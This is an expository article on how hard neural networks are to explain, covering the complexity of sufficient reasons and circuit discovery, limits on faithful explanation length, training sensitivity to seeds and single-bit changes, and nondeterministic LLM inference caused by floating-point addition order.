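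Other classes contain problems for which nobody knows one. For example, imagine a town with a camera at some of its street corners, where each camera sees all the streets that meet at its corner:

| Class | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Does this choice work? | Do these ten cameras see every street? |
| NP | Does any choice work? | Can any ten cameras see every street? |
| coNP | Does every choice work? | Does every set of ten cameras miss a street? |
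| Σ₂ᵖ | Is there a choice that works whatever happens next? | Can we fix ten inputs of a network so that its output stays the same whatever the other inputs are? |
| #P | How many choices work? | How many sets of cameras see every street? |

In each case, checking a single combination is fast, and the difficulty comes from the number of combinations. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. "Complete" has the same meaning for the other classes.

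Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack a fast method. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but the question has been open since 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). It was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* about what would follow if AI settled it. The hardness results below therefore depend on unproven assumptions. If P equalled NP, the Σ₂ᵖ problems would become easy too, although exact counting might stay hard.

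### Three questions about one output

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines three queries about a network with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. It illustrates them with an imagined journal that rejects papers automatically. A rejected author might ask what smallest change would have got the paper accepted, which features were enough for rejection whatever the rest of the paper contained, or what share of papers with a certain feature the journal accepts.

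A tiny network can illustrate all three. Take a town with four corners in a row, A, B, C and D, joined by three streets. The network has one input per corner, which is 1 if the corner has a camera. It has one threshold unit per street, which outputs 1 if there is a camera at either end, and an output unit that needs all three street units to be on. When there are no cameras, the network outputs 0:

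| Query | Answer for the town with no cameras |
|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs we must change to flip the output? | Two, for example B and C |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output, whatever the others are? | Two, for example A and B, because the street between them stays unseen |
| If we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give a 1? | With A fixed at 0, three out of eight |

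A set of inputs that fixes the output is called a sufficient reason.

For a single threshold unit, the first two queries only require sorting the inputs. Suppose a unit has weights 4, 3, −2 and 1 and a threshold of 4. The inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1 give a sum of 8, so the output is 1. Changing each input alone would lower the sum by 4, 3, 2 and 1. Changing the first input leaves a sum of 4, which still reaches the threshold. Changing the second as well leaves a sum of 1, so the output flips. No other pair lowers the sum by more, so there is no need to try the others.

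The same order gives the smallest sufficient reason. If we hold the first two inputs at 1, they contribute 7, and the others can lower the sum only to 5. If we hold only the first, the sum can fall to 2. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has two inputs.

Counting is harder. This unit outputs 1 for seven of its 16 possible inputs, but there is no general shortcut for finding that number when there are many inputs and the weights have many digits. Barceló and colleagues proved that the counting query is #P-complete even for one unit. They compared single units with multilayer perceptrons and with decision diagrams, which are flow charts that check one input at a time and never check the same input twice on any path:

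| Query | One threshold unit | Decision diagram | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

Neither of the two simpler models, decision trees and single threshold units, is always easier to explain than the other. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which many people consider highly transparent. Counting is easy for decision trees but hard for a single unit.

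Counting for one unit is also easier than it appears from the table. If 100 inputs have whole-number weights between −10 and 10, there are at most 1,001 possible sums, so a program can go through the inputs one at a time and tally how many combinations reach each sum. Even when the weights have many digits, a fast method can approximate the true count as closely as we like. Under the usual assumptions, neither shortcut is available for multilayer perceptrons.

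### Why a network is harder than a unit

Each input to a single unit contributes a fixed amount to the sum, but the value of a camera in the camera network depends on where the other cameras are. If there is already a camera at B, adding one at C covers the last street, while adding one at A covers nothing new. So ranking the inputs separately doesn't work.

The camera network can be built for any town, with one unit per street and one output unit. If the town has no cameras, the smallest change that flips the output is the smallest set of cameras that covers every street. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete and which Barceló and colleagues used in their proof. A fast method for explaining networks would therefore solve the camera problem for every town.

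Sufficient reasons are harder still, because even checking one can be difficult. In the camera network, we can test whether some cameras are enough by switching off all the others, which is always the worst case. In a general network, no single setting of the other inputs is always the worst case, so with 50 free inputs a checker may have to consider about 10¹⁵ combinations. Finding the smallest sufficient reason also requires searching over sets of inputs.

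These results hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so they don't explain why deep networks might be harder to understand than shallow ones. Barceló and colleagues did find a difference using a finer measure of difficulty, which assumes that only a few inputs may change. By that measure, the smallest-change query is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The result requires weights with few digits and depends on another unproved conjecture.

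### Worst cases and ordinary cases

NP-completeness describes a problem's hardest cases, and most cases may be much easier. According to Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a blog post about teaching the subject, good software can often solve practical examples of NP-complete problems or come close. An NP-completeness proof used to be a reason to give up, but is now a reason to try other approaches.

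The same post mentions an even stronger impossibility result, Rice's theorem. No method, however long it runs, can answer every question about what an arbitrary computer program computes. Programmers still understand most well-designed programs because they know how the programs are supposed to work. Ordinary software is subject to a stricter theoretical limit than a trained network, but it is usually much easier to understand, probably because somebody designed it. This considerably weakens the case that worst-case hardness is the main cause of opacity.

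Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only worst cases, and they don't claim that their measure is the definitive meaning of interpretability. A small sufficient reason could also be useless to a person. For example, 40 pixels may be the smallest set that fixes the network's answer, but a person could know which pixels they are and still not know what the network recognised.

Some related questions are easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) allows an explanation to hold with a certain probability, and compares explanations of one output with explanations averaged over a dataset. When explaining one output, fixing one more input can make the explanation worse. Suppose the data are the four combinations of two binary inputs, and the output is 1 except when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The input 1, 1 gives the output 1, as do three quarters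 of the data. If we fix the first input at 1, only half of the matching examples give that output.

This cannot happen with the average, because fixing more inputs never lowers it. For example, two random examples have the same output 62.5 per cent of the time if nothing is fixed, and 75 per cent of the time if they must share the first input. A program can therefore start with all the inputs fixed and drop them one at a time, stopping when dropping any other input would take the average below the required probability. No smaller part of the remaining set would then be enough on its own.

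For a fixed dataset, this method computes an average explanation quickly for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. The same task for a single output is NP-hard, and Bassan and colleagues also proved that no fast method can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest. An average explanation could help a regulator see what a lending model generally relies on, but it wouldn't show an applicant why the model refused them a loan.

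### Finding a circuit inside the network

Many researchers look for explanations inside the network rather than in its inputs. They search for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. (In complexity theory, a threshold circuit is a whole network.) Experiments are needed to tell whether researchers have found such circuits in real models, but theorists can study how hard the search is.

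Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network after we remove all the other units. It has local coverage if this holds for a given input or a finite set of inputs, and global coverage if it holds for every possible input. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so a circuit has to be small to be interesting, and "small" can be defined in several ways.

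Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate these meanings with a toy network. It has six parts, and its output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Parts 1 to 3 copy the inputs x₂, x₁ and x₁. Parts 4 and 5 both compute the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, and part 6 is always 0. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂. Slightly adapted, the example gives four kinds of circuit:

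| Parts kept | Kind | What happens if we remove more |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal | Removing part 1 breaks it, but part 6 can go |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it, but 2 and 3 can go together |
| 2 and 4 | Minimal | Removing either or both breaks it |
| 1 | Smallest | Nothing smaller works |

The last two circuits are both correct for every input, but they suggest different mechanisms. One copies x₂, while the other recovers it by combining x₁ with an exclusive-or. So even a perfect search can leave researchers with more than one possible explanation of the network.

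Adolfi and colleagues proved that most of the natural questions about circuits are hard:

| Query | Local coverage | Global coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the sufficient circuits of at most a given size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a few units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few units that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
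| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | P | Open |

Finding a small sufficient circuit is hard even in shallow networks, as one of the proofs shows. The clique problem asks whether a group of people includes, say, four who are all friends with one another. We can turn it into a network with one input unit, one unit per person, one unit per friendship and one output unit. A friendship unit is on only if the units for both friends are on, and the output unit is on only if at least six friendship units are on. A sufficient circuit with at most 12 units must include the input unit, the output unit and six friendship units, which leaves room for at most four people. Six friendships among four people mean that they are all friends with one another, so finding the circuit solves the clique problem.

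This network is easy to run because it has only four layers, counting the input and output, and its connections have weights of 0 or 1. The hard part is choosing 12 units out of many, and the difficulty grows with the number of people rather than the number of layers.

Finding a sufficient circuit is also hard when the circuit is small. A network of 1,000 units contains about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten units. Some NP-complete problems, including vertex cover, can be solved by methods whose running time grows steeply only with the size of the solution, which would mean roughly 2¹⁰ × 1,000 steps for a solution of ten out of 1,000. Under a standard conjecture, no such method exists for small sufficient circuits, even if the number of layers and the sizes of the weights are also small.

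Approximation often fails too. Suppose a fast method always found a circuit within five units of the smallest. We could place six copies of a network side by side and require all six to output 1. The method would include at most five extra units in total, so at least one copy would have none, and its circuit would be an exact solution. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast methods that get as close as we like to the smallest size, and several kinds of fast method that are usually right. These results don't rule out weaker guarantees, such as a circuit whose size is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest.

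### Circuit queries that stay easy

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input is easy because a program can use binary search. It lists the units in some order and switches off the first half. If the output is still right, it switches off more, and if not, it switches some back on. It ends with a circuit that gives the right output but would fail if the program also switched off the next unit on the list. For a million units, this takes about 20 runs of the network.

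The search guarantees that at least one unit in the circuit matters, but many of the others may be useless. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automatic methods, which remove one component at a time, succeed largely because they solve this easier problem. That would also explain why these methods often return circuits that have unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

It is also easy to find units that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another. Checking whether an output stays the same no matter which few units are removed from a suspect group is hard in general, but manageable if the group is small. A group of 15 units has only 32,768 combinations to try.

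Trained networks might have a helpful structure that the worst cases lack, since nobody trains a network to encode the clique problem in its connections. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, but they argue that the evidence so far points the other way, because existing search methods often produce conflicting results or find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is only suggestive, because a poor search method can fail even on an easy problem. The theorems show that no fast method works for all networks, assuming P and NP differ, but not that any particular language model is a hard case.

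A model's structure can make it feasible to find even an explanation that holds for every possible input. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) examined a digit classifier whose input is 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine the classifier's answer on each of 510 test images, but 15 were necessary to cover all 4.3 billion possible inputs. The classifier was a decision tree, so Simas could compare its branches instead of trying every input. Most of the possible inputs look nothing like digits, so someone who uses the classifier only on real digits may reasonably prefer the 11-block explanation.

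### How long a faithful explanation must be

The results so far concern the time it takes to find an explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, instead asked how long a completely faithful explanation has to be, even if finding it costs nothing. They proved that, for any input x and output y,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L + 2 log₂(L + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives output y for input x. The perplexity is 1/Q(y|x), so the first term is its logarithm. If the AI gives the right output a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and the first term is 3 bits. A good AI has a low average.

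L is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does with input x. Such an explanation is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision.

C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A long series of coin flips usually has no description much shorter than itself. The constant c depends on the programming language and the interpreting program, but not on the AI.

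The inequality follows from a simple idea about compression:

1. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities.
2. With those probabilities, they can encode y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits by giving likely outputs short codes.
3. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct y, once a few extra bits mark where the explanation ends. They therefore form a program for y.
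4. No program for y can be shorter than the shortest one, which has length C(y|x).

Suzuki and Wang get their main result by averaging over the inputs and correct outputs that occur in the AI's environment. On average, the log perplexity plus the length of the explanation is at least the complexity of the outputs, up to small terms. For example, if the complexity averages 10,000 bits and the log perplexity averages 4,000, the explanation needs nearly 6,000 bits on average, or about 850 characters at 7 bits each.

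Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can understand, and complete faithfulness. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness, since the environment is usually given and nobody wants to give up performance or understandable explanations. Regulators should assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete.

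Length is a stand-in for understanding here because a person can't understand a text that is too long to read. The weights are a completely faithful explanation, but a person reading nonstop at an ordinary speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so a model with 7 billion parameters of 4 bits each would take about seven years to read. Some long texts are easy to understand because they are repetitive, but a repetitive text has a short equivalent, and the inequality applies to that too.

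The inequality is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Suzuki and Wang draw. A program can always produce an output by containing it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of y. If a chatbot's answers average 300 words, the inequality can't require explanations that average much more than that, which is short enough for people to read. The required length becomes unmanageable only for very long outputs, or if we also count the network's internal values as output, as Suzuki and Wang allow. A single explanation covering every input might have to be far longer, but this inequality doesn't show by how much.

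Nobody can calculate the complexity of an environment such as human conversation, either. People have long tried and failed to produce good text with small programs, and Suzuki and Wang infer from this that the complexity is high. These failures are reasonable evidence, but they aren't part of the proof.

Understanding requires a short explanation, but shortness is far from sufficient. Suppose a short program generates training data and trains a network on it with a fixed seed. The program describes the finished network with complete fidelity, because anyone can run it and recover every weight, but it does not reduce prediction opacity at all.

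The inequality does not apply to partial explanations. A doctor, for example, may only need to know whether a network relied on a tumour or on a mark left by the scanner. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts that matter for the application, and they leave the limits on approximately faithful explanations for later work.

### Circuits that come with a proof

Hadad and colleagues show that some strong guarantees can be proved for small trained networks. They used verification software, which can prove that a network's outputs stay within certain bounds for every input in a region. To test a circuit, they ran it alongside the full network on the same inputs. The circuit passed if the verifier could prove that the two outputs never differed by more than a set amount for any input within a small distance of the chosen images. This coverage is between local and global, because each region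 contains infinitely many inputs but only a small part of all possible ones.

Their program started with the whole network and removed components one at a time, as long as the verifier could still prove agreement. They compared it with the usual approach, which tests agreement only on sample inputs. Each method produced 100 circuits for each of four image tasks. The components were single units for handwritten digits and filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different places, for the other tasks:

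| Task | Average components, sampling | Average components, proof | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time per circuit, sampling | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

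All the circuits with proofs held throughout the region, by construction. On average, they needed at most about three more components than the sampled circuits, so the sampled circuits were often only slightly too small. But the proofs took thousands of times longer than sampling.

A circuit can also depend on what replaces the removed components. Researchers often set their outputs to zero or to an average, and both choices are somewhat arbitrary. When Hadad and colleagues let the removed components take any values they could have for inputs in the region, only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with those two choices still agreed with the network. The verifier could find circuits of similar size that always agreed.

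When a circuit must satisfy both kinds of agreement, adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, under certain conditions on the allowed values. This property did not hold in the toy network with six parts, where adding part 2 to part 1 spoils the answer. When it does hold, removing components one at a time is enough to reach a minimal circuit, meaning that no set of the remaining components can be removed without breaking it.

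Finding the smallest circuit is still hard in the worst case, but Hadad and colleagues sometimes managed it. They looked for groups of up to three components where every working circuit must include at least one member of the group. If two such groups have no member in common, every working circuit must contain at least two components. With more groups, a working circuit can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of each group. In some runs, the circuit they had already found was the same size as this set, which proved that no smaller circuit would work.

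This is direct evidence that trained networks need not be worst cases. But the networks were small image models from a verification competition, and Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The proof also shows only that the circuit agrees with the network, so a person still has to work out what the 19 remaining filters do.

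## Experiments that change one number in a network

A circuit with a proof describes one trained network. Training from slightly different starting weights would have produced another network, perhaps with different circuits. Experimenters can measure how much this matters by repeating a training run exactly, except for one number that they choose to change.

### A hundred networks for each source of randomness

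Summers and Dinneen tested which source of randomness makes training runs differ. They trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data, reaching about 90 per cent accuracy. Every source except the fast hardware routines had its own seed, so they could train 100 networks that differed only in that source. To test the hardware routines, they left that variation switched on and fixed everything else.

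| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random flips and crops of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware routines | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of the above | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

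Varying all four sources gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points, hardly more than varying any one of them. If their contributions were independent, their variances would add up and the standard deviation would be about 0.47 points. Completely new starting weights had no more effect than the hardware routines, although in one test the routines changed the result of a single operation by only 0.003 per cent.

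The networks were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Averaging the predictions of two networks raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, which could not happen if both always gave the same answers.

### Changing a single bit

The last row of the table suggests why the sources are so alike. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer to the next number the computer can store, then trained the network again with every random choice kept the same. Such a step could take a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, a change of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

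After one pass through the data, the accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 points. After two passes the gap was 2.33 points, and after three it was 10.42, with one network at 41.27 per cent and the other at 30.85. By the end the gap had almost closed, with the original network at 90.0 per cent and the altered one at 90.12 per cent.

The large gap after three passes was therefore temporary, but the networks continued to disagree about individual images. When Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks, each with a different bit altered, pairs of them disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the test images. Any source of randomness that affects the weights changes them by at least one bit, so each source sets off the same divergence, and adding more makes little difference.

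The same pattern appeared in a small language model of an older design than the transformer. Two copies with different starting weights disagreed on 17.3 per cent of their next-word predictions, and two copies that differed by one bit disagreed on 17.7 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, disagreement was 20.7 per cent with all sources of randomness together and 20.6 per cent with a one-bit change. The pattern held only partly for handwritten digits, which networks classified with over 99 per cent accuracy. A one-bit change there produced only about half as much disagreement as all the sources together.

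In linear models, which have no hidden layer, changing one bit did not alter a single prediction, and the weights stayed extremely close to those of the unaltered model throughout training. The loss of a linear model has a single valley, so gradient descent moves towards the same place from both starting points. Adding one fully connected hidden layer removed this stability. A one-bit change then made the two models disagree on 23.4 per cent of images, nearly as many as all the sources together.

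### When training is most sensitive

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated how this sensitivity changes during training. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Train a network for a chosen number of steps.
2. Copy it, and slightly change the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches and the same random alterations of the images.
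4. Compare the two trained networks.

Without the change in step 2, the copies stayed exactly identical.

The main comparison used the loss barrier between the two copies. If we move in a straight line from one copy's weights to the other's, changing all the weights together, the barrier is the most the loss rises above the level expected from the two ends. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and should return the input unchanged. It works perfectly if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0, so the output is always 0. For an input of 1, the squared error rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the barrier is 1.

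The two networks in this example compute the same function, so a barrier alone does not prove that two networks behave differently. They might, for instance, have the same units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues checked this by rearranging one copy's units to match the other's as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink. A better matching method might have lowered them. But pairs with higher barriers also responded less similarly in their last hidden layers, which suggests that the differences were real.

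In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause a barrier, even though the change was well below the size of ordinary hardware variation. The same small changes led to much lower barriers when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training, after about a third of one pass through the data. Halfway through training, only a change about a tenth as large as the starting weights caused a barrier. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, and so were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at first, but changes at the very start caused barriers even with both adjustments.

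Networks already trained on another task were usually far more stable. Kwok and colleagues took a network trained to sort pictures into 100 categories and trained it further on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Changes of up to 1 per cent of the scale of the starting weights caused no measurable barrier.

But more pre-training sometimes made a network less stable. For two language tasks, a BERT model with 2 million steps of pre-training had higher barriers than versions with 20,000 or 200,000. OLMo, a language model with a billion parameters, also became less stable with more pre-training when the new task was school mathematics. Kwok and colleagues suspect that a model can fit its original data so closely that it becomes fragile when it is trained on something else, but they did not test this explanation.

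### Is training chaotic?

The term "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, as they did in the tent network. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth during training, either in the barriers or in the distance between the two copies' weights.

The final distance also hardly depended on the size of the initial change. In one test with a pre-trained network, making the change 1,000 times larger raised the final distance only from 39.4 to 40.4. If differences grew exponentially throughout, the final distance should also have been about 1,000 times larger.

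These measurements do not rule out a short burst of exponential growth at the beginning. If a difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ doubled at every step, it would reach 1 after 31 steps, well within the nearly 300 steps that Summers and Dinneen's networks took in their first three passes. The growth would then have to slow down. But a chaotic system normally stays sensitive for as long as it runs, while these networks quickly became less sensitive. Training is very sensitive to its starting point, but comparing it to chaos is misleading if that implies the sensitivity lasts.

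### One push or many

Summers and Dinneen seem to contradict this result. They trained networks identically at first, then let one source of randomness vary. Even when the variation began after 50 of the 500 passes, the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as when it was there from the start. The spread shrank only gradually as they delayed the variation further. They concluded that the beginning of training is not especially sensitive, whereas Kwok and colleagues saw sensitivity fall sharply within the first 0.5 per cent of training, equivalent to two and a half passes out of 500.

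Part of the explanation is that Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once and then kept everything the same, whereas Summers and Dinneen allowed new random choices at every remaining step. In Summers and Dinneen's linear models, a one-bit change altered none of the predictions, but when all the sources of randomness varied throughout training, pairs of models disagreed on 5.5 per cent of images. Even a stable process can produce different results if it is disturbed repeatedly. Kwok and colleagues also compared the two procedures directly and found that a single change the size of one step's noise caused lower barriers than continuing noise did.

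They also measured different things. Two networks can have no barrier between them and still classify some images differently, so the barriers could vanish while the accuracies still varied. Earlier experiments by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues support this, because barriers disappeared if the noise began after the first few passes, even though it then continued to the end of training.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, ran an experiment that helps to distinguish between these explanations. Jordan made a single change, as Kwok and colleagues did, but counted differing predictions, as Summers and Dinneen did. Multiplying one weight by 1.001 before training led to disagreement on 5.14 per cent of images after 128 passes, compared with 5.19 per cent for networks with entirely different seeds. The later in training the change came, the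 less the networks disagreed. So sensitivity to a single change falls as training proceeds, even when measured by individual predictions, and the continuing noise is probably the main reason Summers and Dinneen did not see this.

### Does it matter which network we get?

Jordan argues that most of the variation between runs is harmless. The main evidence comes from a nine-layer network that Jordan trained 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, with 64 passes through the data each time. Accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and some runs exceeded 95 per cent.

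Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half to find out whether the best-scoring seeds had produced better networks. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so their advantage on the first half came mostly from chance.

Networks can disagree about many images and still be about equally accurate. Suppose every network gives the same answer on 9,000 test images and has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. Two networks will then disagree on about 500 images, or 5 per cent of the total. The number of correct answers will have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16 images, which is 0.16 percentage points of accuracy. Both figures are close to Jordan's. With 2,140 uncertain images, the disagreement would be 10.7 per cent and the standard deviation 0.23 points, about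 what Summers and Dinneen measured.

Real images differ in how likely a network is to classify them correctly, but in Jordan's runs the errors on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks classified one picture correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97 per cent should have got both right, and 21.83 per cent did.

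This also gives a way to estimate how much the networks really differ in quality. If εᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong, independent errors on n images give the test accuracy a variance of

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For Jordan's networks, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.145 points, while the measured value was 0.149. The small excess in variance comes from some networks being better overall than others. Jordan used this excess to estimate that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

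The networks differed much more on unfamiliar kinds of images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and used the same method to estimate the real variation on several collections:

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 0.034 |
| New images meant to match the originals | 0.071 |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
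| Paintings, cartoons and other renderings | 0.181 |
| Sketches | 0.257 |

Based on the figure for sketches, a group of 50 networks would typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differed by more than a percentage point, even though all 50 would have about the same accuracy on ordinary test images.

One possible explanation is that training leaves some weights close to their random starting values. The slope for a weight in the first layer is proportional to the weight's input. If that input is zero in every training example, the slope is always zero and the weight doesn't change, unless a rule such as weight decay shrinks it. The weight has no effect while its input is zero, but when a new example gives the input another value, the output depends partly on the weight's random starting value. Jordan's results fit a theory of this kind that Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked out for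 a simpler model, but the results don't prove that the theory explains the variation in large networks.

Training can also be unstable on familiar data. When Jordan trained the larger version of BERT to recognise paraphrases, the estimated true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points between runs, ten times that of the smaller version, so choosing the best of several runs would make sense in that case. Networks trained for only four passes over CIFAR-10 also differed substantially in quality.

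Jordan's conclusion is convincing for average accuracy on familiar data, but less reassuring for someone who depends on a single answer. If a network screens medical scans, the seed may change the result for a patient whose scan is among the uncertain ones, even if every seed gives the same overall error rate.

### Why the order of addition matters

The networks in these experiments differed because of their training. A single trained network can also give different answers to the same question. A common reason is that computers round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers.

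Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,004 again, which it also rounds to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Neither total is right, and they differ by 10.

The same thing happens in BF16, a 16-bit format that language models often use. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

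Such differences usually have no visible effect. But choosing the token with the highest score is a kind of threshold, so a tiny difference can change the choice when two scores are nearly equal. The rest of the answer can then change too.

### Different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the same prompt should give the same answer every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3, a model with 235 billion parameters, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

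Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the results were identical to the last bit. The parallel routines that language models normally use for a forward pass add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the amount of work stays the same. The lab concluded that the variation did not come from parallel cores adding their results in whatever order they finished, as many people had thought.

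However, the amount of work varies, because a server processes requests from many users together in batches of different sizes. If the batch is large, each core can add up all the numbers for one part of the result by itself. If it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program may split one sum between several cores and combine their partial totals. In the three-digit example, a single core that works from left to right gets 1,000. If one core holds the 1,000 and another adds the two 4s, the combined total is 1,010. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that no random-number generator has to be involved.

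Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size can affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. This large figure partly reflects the small size of the competition, which has only 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

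Long answers give small differences more chances to change a token. On the competition, the length of that model's answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for a model that answered without long reasoning. In one case, a model's two leading candidates for the next token were "know", at 49.75 per cent, and "have", at 43.91 per cent. On another set-up, "have" led with 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent for "know".

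Overall scores can hide such changes, because improvements on some questions cancel out losses on others. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), a study of language models that fill in many tokens at once, therefore also compares results question by question. In three of its older comparisons, the recorded batch size was 1 in some runs and 32 in others, so those comparisons could not isolate the effect of the setting under study.

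In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on single processors from NVIDIA and Huawei and measured how token probabilities changed when they varied the other questions in the batch. Probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 100 per cent hardly changed. The pattern was similar for every model and processor.

The formula for choosing tokens helps to explain this. With two candidates, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.01, a probability of 50 per cent changes by about 0.25 percentage points, but a probability of 99 per cent changes by only about 0.01 percentage points. Fu and colleagues point out that rounding also affects answers at higher temperatures, where it is harder to notice because the program already chooses at random.

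### Making the answers repeatable

One of the two main remedies is to use more precise numbers, which makes the order of addition less likely to change a token. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation in Yuan and colleagues' competition test fell from 9.15 points to zero, though small differences remained on some other tests. However, 32-bit numbers take more memory and slow the calculations. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for the calculations.

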